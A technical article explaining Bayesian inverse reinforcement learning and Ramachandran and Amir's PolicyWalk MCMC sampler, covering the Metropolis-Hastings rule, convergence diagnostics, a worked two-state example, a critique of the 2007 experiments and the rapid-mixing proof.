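# PolicyWalk and other Markov chain Monte Carlo samplers for reward functions

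## The problem of sampling reward functions

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring what an agent is trying to achieve from a record of what it does. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, a rule that gives each situation a number, and searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. The inverse problem is to find the reward function that would account for observed behaviour, usually an expert's. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) compares this to the study of revealed preferences in economics. Biologists have used inverse reinforcement learning to understand animal behaviour, and engineers use it for tasks whose reward is hard to specify by hand.

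Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) described the set of all rewards that make a given policy optimal and offered three procedures for picking one. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir instead computed a probability distribution over reward functions, giving high probability to those that explain the expert's behavior well and showing how much uncertainty remains. No formula gives the mean or spread of that distribution, even in simple cases, so they explored it with a random walk that visits reward functions in proportion to their probability. Most exact methods since then have done the same.

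### Markov decision processes and planning

The setting is a Markov decision process (MDP). At each step, an agent in state s chooses an action a, and the world moves to the next state s' with probability T(s,a,s'). A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, gives a reward t steps away a weight of γ^t, so later rewards count for less. Ramachandran and Amir let the reward function R depend on the state alone, so for N states it is a list of N numbers. In many later papers, it also depends on the action.

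A policy π assigns an action to each state. Its value V^π(s) is the expected discounted reward from starting in s and following π forever, and Q^π(s,a) is the same quantity when the agent first takes action a and follows π afterwards. The Bellman equations tie the two together:

V^π(s) = R(s) + γ Σ_s' T(s,π(s),s') V^π(s')

Q^π(s,a) = R(s) + γ Σ_s' T(s,a,s') V^π(s')

A policy is optimal exactly when, in every state, it takes an action with the highest Q^π. The Q-values of an optimal policy are the optimal Q-values, Q*(s,a), and they satisfy an equation of their own:

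Q*(s,a) = R(s) + γ Σ_s' T(s,a,s') max_a' Q*(s',a')

The maximum makes this equation nonlinear. For a fixed policy, the Bellman equations are linear and a computer can solve them directly, but finding Q* requires a search, called planning. Policy iteration is one such search. It starts from any policy and solves the N linear equations for V^π. It then computes Q^π(s,a) for every action and switches each state to its best action. It repeats both steps until no switch improves the policy. Since there are finitely many policies and each round improves on the last, the procedure stops at an optimal policy.

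### Why demonstrations leave many rewards possible

Ramachandran and Amir illustrate the ambiguity with an MDP of four states, s0 to s3, and two actions. The expert's optimal action is a1 in every state. In s1, that action leads back to s1 with probability 0.4, to s2 with probability 0.3 and to s3 with probability 0.3; all other moves are deterministic. An observer sees the expert keep returning to s1. A high reward at s1 would explain this, but so would a high reward at s2 or s3, since a1 can lead to either from s1. An algorithm that reports a single reward function has to select one of these explanations, although the demonstrations provide little basis for the choice.

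More data does not always narrow down the reward. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note that a constant reward makes every action optimal, so it is compatible with any optimal behaviour. They also consider an expert who chooses at random but favours better actions, and an observer who knows every choice probability exactly. With n states and k actions, a reward that depends on both state and action has n × k values. The probabilities in each state sum to one, so the policy has only n × (k − 1) independent values, which leaves n numbers in the reward undetermined, one per state.

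In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly which changes to a reward do not affect the choices of an expert of this kind. The main one is potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s', where Φ is any function of the state. This lowers Q*(s,a) by Φ(s) for every action in s, so the differences between actions stay the same. The other change moves reward between the possible successors of an action while keeping the action's expected reward the same. If the reward depends on the state alone, far fewer such changes are usually possible, but adding a constant to every state's reward still does not affect the expert's choices.

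In practice, there are also few demonstrations. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a second source of uncertainty, in addition to the ambiguity that would remain even with unlimited data. A distribution over rewards can represent both kinds of uncertainty.

### From demonstrations to a posterior

To get such a distribution one needs a model of how rewards produce behaviour. The usual choice makes the expert more likely to take actions with higher optimal Q-values:

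p(a | s, R) = exp(αQ*(s,a)) / Σ_a' exp(αQ*(s,a'))

The rationality coefficient α sets how strongly the expert favours the better action. Suppose a state offers two actions whose Q* values differ by 1. The expert picks the better action with probability 0.5 at α = 0, 0.73 at α = 1, and 0.993 at α = 5.

The demonstrations D are a list of state-action pairs. If the expert's policy does not change over time, the choices are independent given R, and the likelihood p(D | R) is the product of p(a | s, R) over the list. The full likelihood also includes the transition probabilities, but these do not depend on R, and *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) shows that they cancel in what follows.

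The other ingredient is a prior p(R), which expresses what one believed about the reward before seeing the expert. A simple example is the uniform prior, under which every reward between −Rmax and Rmax is equally plausible in each state. Bayes' rule combines the two into the reward posterior:

p(R | D) = p(D | R) p(R) / p(D)

If two rewards predict the same behaviour, their likelihoods are equal, so the ratio of their posterior probabilities equals the ratio of their priors, however many demonstrations the expert gives. The posterior therefore keeps the ambiguity that the demonstrations leave, and divides probability among such rewards according to the prior.

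The posterior over reward functions is hard to compute because its denominator, p(D), is the integral of p(D | R) p(R) over all reward functions. This space has one dimension per state, so tabulating it is feasible only for very small problems. With 16 states and ten candidate values for each, there are already 10^16 reward functions to evaluate.

### The Metropolis-Hastings rule

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) avoids computing the integral. It builds a random walk, or chain, whose next position depends only on the current one, and chooses the moves so that in the long run the walk visits each point in proportion to its probability. Averages over the visited points then approximate averages over the posterior. *Monte Carlo sampling methods using Markov chains and their applications* (Hastings, 1970) introduced the standard method, which generalises one that Metropolis and colleagues published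 in 1953.

Suppose the chain is at reward function R. The algorithm draws a candidate R', the proposal, from some distribution q(R' | R), for example by nudging the reward of one state up or down. It then computes

A(R → R') = min{ 1, [p(R' | D) q(R | R')] / [p(R | D) q(R' | R)] }

and draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is at most A, the chain moves to R'. Otherwise it stays at R, and R counts as visited once more. When a nudge from R to R' is as likely as the nudge back, the two q terms cancel and only the posterior densities matter. The chain then always moves to a more probable reward function, and it moves to one a quarter as probable one time in four.

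The posterior enters this rule only as a ratio. Writing out Bayes' rule for both points gives

p(R' | D) / p(R | D) = [p(D | R') p(R')] / [p(D | R) p(R)]

and p(D), which was the same in both, has gone. *A First Course in Monte Carlo Methods* (2024) counts this among the main attractions of the method: it works for a target known only up to a constant. The sum in the denominator of the expert model is another matter. It depends on R through Q*, so it differs between the two points and has to be computed for each.

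The expert's choices affect how often the chain accepts a move. If α = 1, the prior is uniform, and the expert chose the first of two actions once, the acceptance probability is easy to calculate. Under R that action is better by 1, so its probability is 0.73. Under R' the two actions are equally good, so its probability is 0.5. The chain therefore accepts a move from R to R' with probability 0.5/0.73, or about 0.68. If the expert made the same choice twenty times, the acceptance probability drops to 0.68²⁰, or roughly 1 in 2,000.

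What makes the rule correct is a property called detailed balance. Once the chain has settled, it moves from R to R' as often as it moves from R' to R. With K(R,R') for the probability of proposing R' from R and then accepting it,

p(R | D) K(R,R') = p(R' | D) K(R',R)

For example, if a reward R is four times as probable as R', the chain is at R four times as often. It accepts the move to R' only a quarter of the time but always accepts the move back, so the two flows match. *Markov Chain Monte Carlo on Finite State Spaces* (2019) gives the short proof that this is enough. Summing both sides over all R yields p(R' | D) on the right, because the probabilities of staying at R' or moving to any other reward add up to one. So if the chain's position follows the posterior at one step, it also follows the posterior at the next.

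Detailed balance ensures only that once the chain's samples follow the posterior, they continue to do so. To converge from an arbitrary start, the chain must also be able to reach every region with positive posterior probability, and a badly chosen proposal can leave it stuck where it began. Even when the chain is certain to converge in the limit, detailed balance does not determine how quickly.

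### Judging a finite chain

In practice every chain is finite, and statisticians have developed standard measures of how far to trust one. The early positions still reflect the starting point, so users discard them as burn-in, or warm-up. Margossian and Gelman (2023), in *For how many iterations should we run Markov chain Monte Carlo?*, suggest discarding roughly the first half of each chain by default.

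The positions that remain are not independent, since each is a small step from the one before. Autocorrelation measures this: ρ_t is the correlation between the chain's values t steps apart. It determines the effective sample size (ESS), the number of independent draws that would estimate a posterior mean equally well. For a chain of N draws,

ESS = N / (1 + 2 Σ_t ρ_t)

where the sum runs over t = 1, 2, 3 and so on. If the correlation is 0.99 after one step and shrinks by the same factor with each further step, the denominator is 199, and 10,000 draws are worth about 50. Bajgar and colleagues' 2024 paper describes the dilemma this creates for random proposals: large jumps mostly meet rejection, and small ones produce tightly correlated samples. A chain that sheds the influence of its start quickly and covers the whole posterior mixes well; one with correlations like those in the example mixes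 slowly.

The third measure, R-hat, compares several chains started in different places. Let W be the average variance within the chains, and B the variance of the chains' means multiplied by N, the length of each chain. Then

R-hat = √( [ (N − 1)/N × W + B/N ] / W )

If the chains have all covered the same distribution, their means nearly agree and R-hat is close to 1. If they are exploring different regions, B and R-hat are both large. Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019), in *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization*, recommend at least four chains, an R-hat below 1.01 and a total effective sample size above 400. They also show how the older version of R-hat can fail. In one simulation, one of the four chains had only a third of the variance of the others, yet R-hat stayed well under 1.1, the threshold then in common use, in all 1,000 repetitions. Their improved version, which uses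 the ranks of the draws and their distances from the median, detects this problem.

Ramachandran and Amir describe reward posteriors as typically multimodal, meaning that they have several separate peaks, as one might expect from the four-state example. If every chain settles on the same peak, the chains will agree, so comparing them will not reveal that they have all missed the other peaks.

Fewer draws are often enough for the estimate itself. Margossian and Gelman fitted a model of an influenza outbreak with 4,000 draws and again with 40, an effective sample size of about 20, and the short runs gave the same answer about recovery time for a doctor's practical purposes. But R-hat in the short runs ranged from 0.95 to 1.22, so those runs alone could not have shown that the answer was sound. I think sampling reward functions requires closer to 4,000 draws than 40, given the peaks in the posterior.

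### The cost of a single comparison

The likelihood of a proposed reward function depends on its optimal Q-values, which the sampler must compute by planning. In many other statistical models, each likelihood evaluation takes a fraction of a second, so a long chain is only tedious. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes the usual method, in which the sampler solves the whole MDP again for each sampled reward. *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) lists this inner planning problem among the main limitations of the MCMC approach. Rejected proposals take as much computation as accepted ones, because the sampler must compute the optimal Q-values before accepting or rejecting a proposal.

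The total computation is the number of steps multiplied by the work in each step. With the autocorrelation of the earlier example, 400 effective draws take 79,600 steps, or about 160,000 if half of each chain is discarded as burn-in. Every step requires solving a planning problem. Each round of policy iteration within that step solves N linear equations, and the work grows with the cube of N if they are solved by direct elimination. PolicyWalk, Ramachandran and Amir's sampler, reduces the work per step by starting each search from the previous optimal policy, while later samplers use gradients to get more out of each step.

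## 2007: PolicyWalk, a random walk over a grid of rewards

Ramachandran and Amir built PolicyWalk from an older sampler, GridWalk. Their one addition was to store an optimal policy for the current reward function alongside the function itself. If that policy is still optimal for the next candidate reward function, the sampler does not have to plan again.

### The grid and the choice of a neighbour

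*Geometric Random Walks* (Vempala, 2005) describes GridWalk as one of three ways to walk at random through a convex region, meaning a region that contains the straight line between any two of its points. The walk visits only points whose coordinates are all multiples of a fixed spacing δ. At each step it picks one coordinate at random and raises or lowers it by δ. If the new point lies outside the region, the walk stays where it is. GridWalk therefore visits all grid points equally often. Adding the Metropolis-Hastings rule makes it visit them in proportion to some function f, by moving from x to the chosen neighbour y with probability min{1, f(y)/f(x)}.

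In PolicyWalk, each point on the grid is a reward function, with one coordinate per state, and f is the reward posterior. Under the uniform prior, the region is the box in which every reward lies between −Rmax and Rmax. With two states, Rmax = 1 and δ = 0.2, each reward can take 11 values, so the grid has 121 points. Each point away from the edge has four neighbours, or 2N neighbours if there are N states.

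The walk proposes each neighbour with probability 1/(2N) and the reverse move with the same probability, so the q terms in the acceptance rule cancel. This holds at the edges only because the walk stays put when it draws a point outside the box. If it chose only among neighbours inside the box, it would propose each of a corner's N neighbours with probability 1/N but propose the move back to the corner with probability 1/(N + 1), and the q terms would no longer cancel.

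Because of the grid, the target also differs slightly from the continuous posterior. Eleven equally likely, evenly spaced values from −1 to 1 have a variance of 0.40, compared with 0.33 for a continuous uniform distribution over the same range. Reducing the spacing to 0.02 lowers the grid's variance to 0.34, but the chain then needs at least 100 accepted moves, instead of 10, to take one state's reward from the bottom of its range to the top.

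### The steps of the algorithm

PolicyWalk runs as follows, with R for the current reward function and R̃ for the proposal.

1. Pick a random grid point R.
2. Find an optimal policy π for R by policy iteration.
3. Pick one of R's neighbours, R̃, with equal probability for each.
4. Compute Q^π(s,a,R̃), the Q-values of the old policy under the new reward, for every state and action.
5. Check whether any state has an action with a higher Q^π than the action π takes there. If so, run policy iteration for R̃, starting from π, and let π̃ be the result. If not, let π̃ be π.
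6. With probability min{1, P(R̃,π̃) / P(R,π)}, move to R̃ and store π̃. Otherwise stay at R and keep π.
7. Go back to step 3.

P(R,π) is the likelihood times the prior, with Q^π in place of Q*. The published pseudocode returns only the reward function at which the chain ends. The average of R over all steps of the chain estimates the posterior mean.

Plain GridWalk would have to plan from scratch instead of running PolicyWalk's steps 4 and 5. PolicyWalk saves more computation when step 4 is fast and step 5 rarely finds a better action.

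### Evaluating the old policy under the new reward

Let T^π be the matrix whose row for state s contains the probabilities T(s,π(s),s') of moving to each state s' under the policy. The N Bellman equations for V^π then become a single equation between vectors:

V^π = R + γT^π V^π

Moving the last term to the left gives (I − γT^π)V^π = R, where I is the identity matrix, and therefore

V^π = (I − γT^π)^(-1) R

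The inverse always exists. The lecture notes *Policy Iteration* explain this with the geometric series 1/(1 − x) = 1 + x + x² + …, which has a counterpart for matrices:

(I − γT^π)^(-1) = I + γT^π + γ²(T^π)² + …

Each row of T^π sums to one, and so does each row of its powers, so the terms shrink like γ^t and the series converges. Since (T^π)^t contains the probabilities of being in each state after t steps, the entry in row s and column j of the inverse is the expected number of visits to j starting from s, with later visits discounted. Each row of the inverse sums to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9.

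The inverse depends on the policy and the transition probabilities but not on the reward. A proposal changes the reward of a single state j by δ, up or down. If it goes up,

V^π(R̃) − V^π(R) = δ × (column j of the inverse)

and if it goes down, the sign flips. A sampler that has stored the inverse can thus update all N values with N multiplications and N additions. It then gets the Q-values from the Bellman equation for Q^π, looking one step ahead for each action.

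Ramachandran and Amir point out that step 4 is efficient because Q^π is linear in the rewards when π is known. They do not specify what the program should store, and keeping the inverse is one way to use the linearity.

Suppose a problem has 100 states and four actions. Solving for V^π by direct elimination takes on the order of 100³, or a million, operations. Looking one step ahead takes another 40,000 if every state can follow every other (100 states × 4 actions × 100 successors). Planning from scratch repeats both in every round of policy iteration. With a stored inverse, finding V^π takes about 200 operations and looking ahead still takes 40,000, so step 4 takes roughly a twenty-sixth of the operations in a single round. If each action has at most five possible successors, as in many grid-shaped worlds, looking ahead takes at most 2,000 operations, and the fraction is even smaller.

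### When the old policy is no longer optimal

The test in step 5 compares the actions available in one state, and R̃(s) contributes equally to the Q-value of each. It cancels, so the old policy is still optimal exactly when, for every state s and action a,

Σ_s' [T(s,π(s),s') − T(s,a,s')] V^π(s',R̃) ≥ 0

Because V^π is linear in the rewards, these are linear inequalities, one for each action that π does not take. Together they define the region of reward space where π is optimal. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* characterised this region for the expert's policy, whereas PolicyWalk has one for every policy that is optimal somewhere on the grid. The sampler needs to plan only when a proposal crosses a boundary between regions. A finer grid makes crossings rarer per step, while more states and actions generally mean more boundaries.

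After a crossing, PolicyWalk starts policy iteration from the old policy. Ramachandran and Amir expect the new optimal policy to differ only slightly from the old one, so policy iteration should need only a few rounds to find it. They give no measurements, but the formula for V^π partly supports this. Raising one reward by δ raises the value of every policy by between 0 and δ/(1 − γ). The old policy was optimal before the change, so its value afterwards is at most δ/(1 − γ) below the best, and the same bound holds when the reward falls. An arbitrary policy could be as much as 2Rmax/(1 − γ) below the best. With Rmax = 1, δ = 0.2 and γ = 0.9, the two bounds are 2 and 20.

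*Policy Iteration* proves that each round multiplies the remaining gap by γ or less. Closing a gap from 20 to 2 could therefore take up to 22 rounds at γ = 0.9, and starting from the old policy makes those rounds unnecessary. This is a worst-case figure, and actual searches are usually much shorter. *Improved and Generalized Upper Bounds on the Complexity of Policy Iteration* bounds the number of rounds by a multiple of Nk/(1 − γ) × log(1/(1 − γ)) for N states and k actions. For the problem with 100 states and four actions, the closely related proof in *Policy Iteration* gives a limit of about 6,600 rounds. *Computational Complexity*, a chapter of Kaelbling, Littman and Moore's 1996 survey of reinforcement learning, notes that in practice policy iteration needs fewer rounds than value iteration, its main alternative, but that each round can require a prohibitive amount of computation. Starting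 from a good policy reduces the number of rounds, but each remaining round takes as much computation as before.

A change of policy also changes T^π, which makes the stored inverse out of date. Computing a new inverse from scratch takes on the order of N³ operations. If the new policy differs in a single state, only one row of T^π changes, and the Sherman-Morrison formula can update the inverse in about N² operations. If the chain then rejects the proposal, it keeps the old policy, and the work of finding the new one is wasted.

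### A worked example with two states

Suppose there are two states, s1 and s2, and two actions, stay and switch. Stay always keeps the agent in its current state, and switch always moves it to the other. Let γ = 0.9, α = 1 and δ = 0.2, with a uniform prior over rewards between −1 and 1. The only demonstration is the expert choosing switch in s1.

Suppose the chain starts at R = (0.4, 0.6), where the first number is the reward of s1. The better state is s2, so the optimal policy is to switch in s1 and stay in s2. Under this policy both states lead to s2, and the matrices are

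T^π = [0 1; 0 1]

(I − 0.9T^π)^(-1) = [1 9; 0 10]

with a semicolon between rows. Multiplying the inverse by R gives V(s1) = 0.4 + 9 × 0.6 = 5.8 and V(s2) = 10 × 0.6 = 6. In s1, switching has a Q-value of 0.4 + 0.9 × 6 = 5.8 and staying has 0.4 + 0.9 × 5.8 = 5.62. The difference is 0.18, so the modelled expert switches with probability 1/(1 + e^(−0.18)), or 0.545.

Now the walk proposes (0.6, 0.6). The reward of s1 has risen by 0.2, so the values change by 0.2 times the inverse's first column, (1, 0). V(s1) becomes 6 and V(s2) stays at 6. Every action in both states now has a Q-value of 6. No action is strictly better than the old policy's, so the sampler keeps that policy and skips policy iteration. The likelihood is 0.5, and the chain accepts the proposal with probability 0.5/0.545 = 0.918.

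Suppose PolicyWalk accepts and then draws (0.8, 0.6). The same column raises V(s1) to 6.2. Under the old policy, switching in s1 is worth 6.2, but staying is worth 0.8 + 0.9 × 6.2 = 6.38, so the test in step 5 fails. It also fails in s2, where switching is worth 6.18 and staying 6. Policy iteration changes both actions at once, and the new policy stays in s1 and switches in s2. Its values are V(s1) = 0.8/(1 − 0.9) = 8 and V(s2) = 0.6 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.8. A second round changes nothing. The old policy's value was 1.8 lower in each state, just within the bound of 2.

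| R(s1), R(s2) | V*(s1), V*(s2) | Q*(s1, stay) | Q*(s1, switch) | Likelihood | Acceptance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.6 | 5.8, 6 | 5.62 | 5.8 | 0.545 | start |
| 0.6, 0.6 | 6, 6 | 6 | 6 | 0.5 | 0.918 |
| 0.8, 0.6 | 8, 7.8 | 8 | 7.82 | 0.455 | 0.910 |

Both moves go to less probable reward functions, but the chain still accepts each more than nine times in ten because one observation of an expert with α = 1 is weak evidence. The likelihood here is 1/(1 + e^(−0.9(R(s2) − R(s1)))), so it depends only on the difference between the two rewards. It ranges from 0.142 at (1, −1) to 0.858 at (−1, 1). Averaging over all 121 grid points gives a posterior mean of about −0.16 for s1 and 0.16 for s2, and the average rewards over a long run of the chain would approach these values.

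In this example, PolicyWalk runs policy iteration for about one proposal in 24, if the sampler rejects points outside the box before evaluating them. Plain GridWalk would run it for every proposal inside the box. The optimal policy changes only where the two rewards are equal, so PolicyWalk has to plan only when the chain is at such a tie and the proposal moves to the side where the stored policy is not optimal. A problem with two states and two policies is very favourable to PolicyWalk, and Ramachandran and Amir do not report the corresponding figure for larger problems.

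### Why reuse does not change the posterior

The acceptance rule uses the optimal Q-values of the proposed reward function, R̃. Several policies can be optimal for the same reward function, but they all have the same Q-values. If the old policy passes the test in step 5, it is optimal for R̃, so Q^π equals Q*. If it fails, the sampler runs policy iteration, which ends at an optimal policy from any starting point, and uses that policy's Q-values. In both cases P(R̃,π̃) is the same as if the sampler had planned from scratch, so GridWalk and PolicyWalk would visit the same reward functions in the same order if given the same start and random numbers.

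For this to hold, the test must cover every state, including those the expert never visited. At (0.6, 0.6) in the example, all policies are optimal, so the sampler might have stored the policy of staying in both states. For the proposal (0.8, 0.6), this policy gives s1 a value of 8 and s2 a value of 6. It passes the test in s1, the only state in the demonstrations, where staying is worth 8 and switching 6.2, but fails in s2, where staying is worth 6 and switching 7.8. A sampler that checked only s1 would keep the old policy, compute a likelihood of 0.142, and accept the move with probability 0.28 instead of 0.91.

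Policy iteration must also run until it converges, because stopping it after a fixed number of rounds can make the acceptance ratio wrong in the same way. Exact ties between policies are common on a grid. *Policy Iteration* warns that two equally good policies can appear to have different values on a computer with finite precision, and that a search without a fixed preference among tied actions can alternate between them. In exact arithmetic, the strict inequality in step 5 keeps the current policy when there is a tie, but rounding errors may trigger a needless search.

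The general conditions for convergence also hold. The likelihood is never zero, so every grid point in the box has positive probability, and steps of δ in one coordinate at a time connect them all. Because each move changes exactly one coordinate by δ, a chain that moved at every step would alternate forever between two halves of the grid. Vempala uses "lazy" chains, which stay put on half of their steps and so cannot alternate this way. PolicyWalk has no such pause, but it stays put whenever it rejects a proposal, which also prevents the alternation.

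### The normaliser in the 2007 formula

The worked example normalises the likelihood over the actions. Ramachandran and Amir also divide by a normaliser but treat it as a constant. Their posterior is proportional to the prior times exp(α Σ Q*(s,a)), where the sum runs over the observed pairs. They argue that the sampler can ignore the normaliser because it uses only ratios of posterior values. This argument holds for p(D) but, as noted earlier, not for the sum over actions.

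Omitting the sum over actions makes a large difference even in the two-state problem. The weight of a reward function becomes exp(Q*(s1, switch)), which is e^6 at (0.6, 0.6) and e^7.82 at (0.8, 0.6). The chain would treat the second reward function as about six times as probable as the first, although the expert switched and switching is the worse action under the second. The weight increases whenever higher rewards raise the value of the observed actions, so raising both rewards by the same amount would increase it without affecting any choice. Bajgar and colleagues keep the sum over actions in their likelihood. It is unclear from the 2007 paper whether the program used in its experiments did so.

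### Tests on random decision problems

Ramachandran and Amir tested PolicyWalk on randomly generated MDPs with between 10 and 1,000 states. They drew the true reward of each state independently from a Gaussian distribution and then simulated two kinds of expert. The first learned its policy by Q-learning, a method that estimates optimal Q-values by trial and error. They controlled its learning rate so that it came reasonably close to the optimal policy without reaching it. The second expert was short-sighted and maximised its expected total reward over the next k steps, with k slightly below the horizon of the problem. (This k is unrelated to the number of actions.)

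They ran PolicyWalk, with a uniform prior, and Ng and Russell's algorithm on the experts' trajectories, and compared the results by reward loss and policy loss. Reward loss is the Euclidean distance between the estimated and true reward vectors. Policy loss is the value lost by following the learned policy instead of the optimal one, summed over states, with both evaluated under the true reward.

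The posterior mean minimises the expected squared error of the reward estimate, and it is also enough to choose a policy. Because V^π is linear in the reward, a fixed policy's average value over the posterior equals its value under the mean reward. The policy with the highest expected value is therefore the optimal policy for the mean reward, so a learner has to plan only once after sampling. In the two-state example, the mean reward is −0.16 for s1 and 0.16 for s2, so the learner should go to s2 and stay there.

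Ramachandran and Amir report a substantial improvement over Ng and Russell's algorithm on both measures and with both experts. They present the results in graphs, not tables. Neither expert chose its actions by the exponential formula, and the Gaussian rewards did not match the uniform prior, so the method did well even though its assumptions were somewhat wrong.

The comparison is less informative about the sampler. Ramachandran and Amir prove that, when the expert is optimal and its whole policy is known, Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the highest peak of the posterior under a Laplacian prior, which favours rewards close to zero. This baseline thus differed from PolicyWalk in its prior and in reporting a peak instead of a mean. The experts were also deliberately imperfect, whereas *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* addresses observed optimal behaviour. Two of its three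 algorithms require the entire policy, and Ramachandran and Amir do not say which of the three they ran.

A low reward loss could also come partly from an estimate that stays close to the centre of the prior. A learner that ignores the demonstrations and guesses a reward of zero in every state is typically about σ√N from the true reward, where σ is the standard deviation of the Gaussian and N is the number of states. With σ = 1 and 1,000 states, this distance is about 32. The graphs do not include this guess as a baseline. Policy loss is better evidence that the method learned from the expert.

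Ramachandran and Amir also compared PolicyWalk's samples with the true posterior on an MDP with 16 states. To sample from the true posterior without a Markov chain, they generated many reward functions and kept those that led the simulated expert to produce the observed trajectory. This method works only for small problems, because in larger ones almost no randomly drawn reward function reproduces a given trajectory. They plotted the rewards of two arbitrary states under both distributions and found them very close. This is the paper's most direct evidence that the sampler works, but it covers only two states of one MDP, and the comparison is by eye.

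### A prior for adventure games

The last experiment concerns the prior. In a simulated adventure game, an agent explores a dungeon, collects treasure and avoids guards and traps. Each state has a list of yes-or-no features that record where the agent is, whether it has the key and whether the door is locked. Two states are neighbours if they differ in one feature, and neighbours often have similar rewards. For example, once the agent has picked up the treasure chest, whether the door is locked hardly affects the reward.

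Ramachandran and Amir expressed this with an Ising prior, a model from the physics of magnets:

p(R) ∝ exp( −J Σ R(s)R(s') − H Σ R(s) )

The first sum runs over pairs of neighbours and the second over all states. J sets how strongly neighbours influence each other, and H shifts all rewards up or down. With the minus sign as written, J has to be negative to make neighbours more likely to have rewards of the same sign.

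The normalising constant of an Ising prior is very hard to compute, but PolicyWalk does not need it. When the chain raises the reward of state s by δ, the ratio of the two priors is

exp( −δ [ J Σ R(s') + H ] )

where the sum covers only the neighbours of s. Compared with the planning problem in the likelihood, this costs almost nothing. A designer can therefore use a complicated prior without slowing the sampler down much per step.

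To test the idea, they filled dungeons with objects from a database of common-sense knowledge and compared the Ising prior with uniform and Gaussian priors. The Ising prior gave a significantly lower reward loss. They don't show the policy loss for these games, so it is unclear how much better the resulting behaviour was.

### Chain length and running time

The 2007 paper gives no chain length, burn-in or running time for any of these experiments. It also omits δ, α and γ, the length of the trajectories and the number of random MDPs of each size. These omissions matter most for the largest problems. With 1,000 states, PolicyWalk proposes a change to any particular reward about once in 1,000 steps, so a million steps give each reward only about 1,000 proposed changes of size δ. Without the settings, nobody can tell whether those chains had covered the posterior or were still close to their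 starting points.

Bajgar and colleagues collected a million samples from PolicyWalk on a grid world of only nine states because successive samples were so strongly correlated. The time per effective sample rose from under a second with nine states to about four minutes with 144. Michini and How (2012), in *Improving the efficiency of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning*, judged the original algorithm too inefficient for "even moderate problem sizes".

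PolicyWalk nevertheless remained in use. Ramachandran (2011), in *Knowledge and Ignorance in Reinforcement Learning*, reports successful applications of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning to robot manipulation and to learning players' preferences in computer games. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses PolicyWalk for one of its environments, but replaces the grid steps with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo proposals. It runs 100 warm-up steps and then draws at most 1,000 samples.

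Ramachandran and Amir offered a proof that, under a uniform prior, the number of steps the original chain needs grows only polynomially with the number of states, but they did not measure its speed.

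## The 2007 proof of fast mixing and its assumptions

A Markov chain is said to mix rapidly if the number of steps it takes to get close to its target distribution grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Ramachandran and Amir note that proofs of rapid mixing are rare. They prove it for their sampler by showing that the reward posterior meets the conditions of an older lemma about random walks on a grid.

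### A lemma about nearly log-concave functions

A positive function F is log-concave if its logarithm f is concave, which means that between any two points f never falls below the straight line joining its values there. The Gaussian density is an example. Such a function has no dips between peaks, so a walk with small steps cannot get trapped on the wrong side of a dip. Applegate and Kannan (1991), in *Sampling and Integration of Near Log-Concave functions*, extended the analysis to functions whose logarithms fall short of concavity by a limited amount.

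Ramachandran and Amir state the result for a cube in n dimensions whose coordinates run from −d to d. F must satisfy two conditions for all points x and y in the cube and all λ between 0 and 1:

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L × max_i |x_i − y_i|

f(λx + (1 − λ)y) ≥ λf(x) + (1 − λ)f(y) − β

GridWalk then comes within ε of F in O(n²d²L²e^(2β) log(1/ε)) steps, where O means "up to a constant factor". The Lipschitz constant L limits how steep f can be. (L is written as α in the 2007 paper, the same letter as the rationality coefficient.) The near-concavity constant β limits how far f can fall below the straight line between any two points on its graph.

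If F is exactly log-concave, β is 0 and the exponential factor is 1. When β is positive, F can have several peaks. The density between two equally high peaks can drop to e^(−β) times their height, and a walk with small steps rarely crosses such a dip. Any bound that covers all these functions must therefore grow exponentially with β.

The rest of the formula agrees with a later analysis of the same walk, Frieze and Kannan's *Log-Sobolev Inequalities and Sampling from Log-Concave Distributions* (1999), which covers functions that are exactly log-concave on a region of diameter D. Apart from logarithmic factors, its bound is proportional to nD²/δ², where δ is the grid spacing. The cube has diameter 2d√n and δ = 1/L, so nD²/δ² equals 4n²d²L², which matches the lemma for β = 0.

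Frieze and Kannan also require the grid to be fine enough that F changes by at most a constant factor within one cell, a condition that the 2007 version of the lemma omits. A spacing of about 1/L ensures this. On a coarser grid, a step could lower the density so much that the walk would almost never accept it.

### Theorem 4 and its proof

Theorem 4 of the 2007 paper applies to an MDP with N states and a uniform prior over rewards between −Rmax and Rmax. If Rmax = O(1/N), PolicyWalk samples the posterior to within ε in O(N² log(1/ε)) steps.

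1. The prior is constant, so drop it, along with the normaliser. This leaves f(R) = α Σ Q*(s_i,a_i,R), where the sum runs over the observed state-action pairs.
2. Choose any policy π and replace Q* by Q^π in the sum. The result, f_π(R), is linear in R. It never exceeds f(R), because no policy does better than an optimal one.
3. Every Q-value lies between −Rmax/(1 − γ) and Rmax/(1 − γ). With N terms in the sum, f is at most αN·Rmax/(1 − γ), and f_π is at least minus that amount. So f_π is never more than β = 2αN·Rmax/(1 − γ) below f.
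4. Take two reward functions, R1 and R2, and a mixture of them, M = λR1 + (1 − λ)R2. Then f(M) ≥ f_π(M) = λf_π(R1) + (1 − λ)f_π(R2) ≥ λf(R1) + (1 − λ)f(R2) − β, which is the lemma's second condition.
5. Since Rmax = O(1/N), β stays bounded as N grows. The Lipschitz constant L is O(N).
6. Put n = N, d = O(1/N) and L = O(N) into the lemma. The bound becomes N² × 1/N² × N² × e^O(1) × log(1/ε), or O(N² log(1/ε)).

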